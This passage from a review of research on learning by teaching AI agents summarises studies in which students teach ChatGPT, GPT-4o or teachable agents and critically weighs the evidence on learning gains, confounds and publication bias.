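The students who taught ChatGPT knew more and wrote clearer outlines, but their solutions were no more correct. They had little practice at finding errors, because ChatGPT usually produced working code. They submitted an average of 1.95 programs within the hour, compared with 2.90 for the others. The preprint suggests that a weaker model, which makes more mistakes, might be a better pupil. Xu and colleagues' results suggest another option, instructing a stronger model to make particular mistakes, since stronger models tend to follow such instructions better.

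The comparison can't show that *teaching* caused the gain, because one group talked to a system that could already produce the answer and the other worked alone. The students may have learned from ChatGPT's code and questions even while it was playing the learner. A third group using ChatGPT as an ordinary assistant would have helped to separate this effect from the effect of teaching.

### Vocabulary, course grades and a comparison with tutoring

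In *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (Uchida, Ishimaru and colleagues, 2026), ten university students each used two systems to study English words they had got wrong in a test. With one system, they corrected a sentence that misused the word, then spent three minutes explaining the correction to GPT-4o, which played a beginner and asked questions. The other system had no language model. Half the students started with each system.

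The results right after studying were mixed, but after three and seven days the students tended to remember more of the words they had taught. Results varied greatly between students, and one scored 60% lower with the teaching system, which he found stressful. Several noticed that the model's questions were repetitive. Students who typed more tended to learn more, but with only ten students, one or two unusual cases could create that pattern.

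Kucharavy and colleagues offered 75 first-year students bonus points for finding the false belief in their model. Only eight reported trying, and five found a real error. Between two exams, those five improved their grades by 0.72 points more, on a scale from 1 to 6, than students who had not taken part. The researchers calculate that if everyone improved as much, the failure rate in the second exam would fall from 28% to 8%.

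That calculation holds only if the 67 students who ignored the exercise would gain as much as the five who volunteered and succeeded. The five may have been studying harder anyway, and the instructor who marked the exams knew who they were. Kucharavy and colleagues point out that the grades rose across the whole course and that the three who tried and failed did not improve. This is slight evidence against the idea that only motivated students benefited, but three students is a very small sample.

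Even with bonus points on offer, nine in ten students did not report trying to teach the chatbot. Some of those who failed said they had assumed it knew the material better than they did, so looking for its errors was pointless. That assumption makes it hard for students to feel responsible for the chatbot as a pupil.

*Learning by Teaching* (2025) describes a computing course in which students taught language models in four assignments. They did better on assignments and projects than students in earlier years, but not significantly better in exams. The teaching may have helped only with the skills the students practised. Another possible explanation is that chatbots had improved since those earlier years, and students can get help from them much more easily on a project than in an exam.

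Unlike these studies, *Chrysalis* (Arun, Vader and colleagues, 2025) compared teaching an AI with being taught by one. In it, 36 computer science students taught GPT-4o about one topic and then learned about another from it, with at least 25 minutes planned for each. Of the 31 who completed the surveys, ten rated teaching higher, 14 rated being tutored higher and seven rated them equally, so there was no clear preference. The quiz was too easy to show which method worked better, with a median score of ten out of ten for both.

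Students wrote about twice as many words when they taught as when they were tutored (a median of 565, against 284). They also admitted gaps in their knowledge less often when teaching, in about 10% of their messages compared with 24%. This is a little worrying, because teaching is supposed to help people notice what they don't understand. But people in a teaching role may notice a gap and not mention it. Everyone taught first and was tutored second, so tiredness or familiarity with the system may explain some of the differences.

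### Preparing, explaining and caring

At least three things could explain why a student learns more by teaching an agent, and each calls for different software. She may study more carefully because she expects to teach. Putting the subject into words may help her organise it. Or she may care about the agent and work harder for its sake.

In 2013, Logan Fiorella and Richard Mayer tested whether students learn more from preparing a short lesson even if they never give it. Expecting to teach helped on an immediate test, but the students who still benefited a week later were those who had given the lesson. This suggests that explaining adds to the benefit of preparing. The study didn't test whether caring about a pupil matters, because the students taught to a camera.

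The result of Chase and colleagues' first study is hard to attribute to explaining, because both groups drew the same kind of map and neither had to explain it in words. The pupils with an agent must have worked harder because they expected to teach, because they cared about the agent, or both. The same reasoning applies to an earlier two-month study they describe. Fifth-graders who taught an agent about rivers made more accurate maps than classmates who had a computer mentor, even though the mentor talked through the classmates' maps exactly as the agent did. The students who had taught the agent also made better maps in a later unit on land ecology, when neither group had an agent or mentor.

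Pupils who care about their agent don't necessarily learn more. *Teaching without learning*, a study of 94 Swedish pupils, found that the protégé effect was much stronger in those who thought their agent was intelligent, but pupils with a stronger protégé effect did not score higher on the knowledge test. Caring probably helps by getting pupils to read and revise, so it won't help much if they spend the extra time on something else, such as SimStudent's game shows.

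Language models may make explaining easier because students can use their own words, but students may find it harder to care about a model that they know is only simulating a learner. In another experiment that Chase and colleagues describe, adults talked about fever with a virtual reality character. Everyone heard the same words, but those who thought a person was controlling the character learned more than those who thought it was a computer program.

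Researchers could separate the three explanations by giving everyone the same text and randomly assigning some to only prepare a lesson, some to also explain it aloud, and some to explain it to an agent and watch the agent take a test. Chase and colleagues propose another comparison, in which some pupils believe they are writing a computer program instead of teaching a character. The researchers expect those pupils to feel less responsible and make less effort.

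### How far to trust the gains

Most of these studies lasted between an hour and a few lessons, too short to show whether the effect lasts once the character is no longer new. Novelty can't explain the difference between the groups in Chase and colleagues' first study, because both used the same new software, but pupils might tire of pretending to teach after a few months. In the eight queens study, only one group had a chatbot, so novelty could be part of the effect.

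The choice of comparison matters more as AI tutors improve. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that they do, under some conditions. A school deciding how to use an hour of computer time therefore needs to know whether teaching an agent works better than being taught by one, not just whether it works better than watching videos. The Chrysalis study addressed this question but could not answer it.

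Small studies are also more likely to be published when their results are positive. Suppose twenty teams each test a useless teaching method on 40 students. By chance, one or two may find a sizeable benefit, and if only those teams publish, the method will look effective. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* looked for this problem in 1,840 results from 67 reviews of AI in education and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. Correcting for it cut the average benefit to 0.196 standard deviations, about a third of the uncorrected figure. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 42nd place.

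The individual results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from great harm to great benefit. The analysis covers all kinds of AI in education, so the correction doesn't apply directly to teachable agents. But the studies of language-model agents have few participants and several outcomes to choose from, which makes such bias likely.

### Does the AI learn anything?

Students who teach an agent in order to learn usually do not improve the AI system itself. Betty's Brain already contains the expert's map, so a pupil who corrects her agent adds nothing to the software. A language model keeps a student's explanation only as text in the conversation. Its parameters do not change, so the next student's agent starts without that explanation. A company could train a later model on such conversations, but Kucharavy and colleagues, for example, did not store theirs. By contrast,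 paid annotators who hope to gain skills produce work that a developer uses.

SimStudent is an exception because it learns rules from its teacher. If the teacher is an expert, the finished program can tutor other people. Further training on another AI's explanations also changed the model in Song and colleagues' experiment, restoring some of the Python knowledge it had lost, though no human pupils took part.

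CoWriter, a small robot from researchers in Switzerland and Portugal, learns from children who find handwriting difficult. It needs their help only because its makers deliberately gave it bad handwriting. The robot asks for help, the child writes a letter for it to copy, and its own letters gradually improve.
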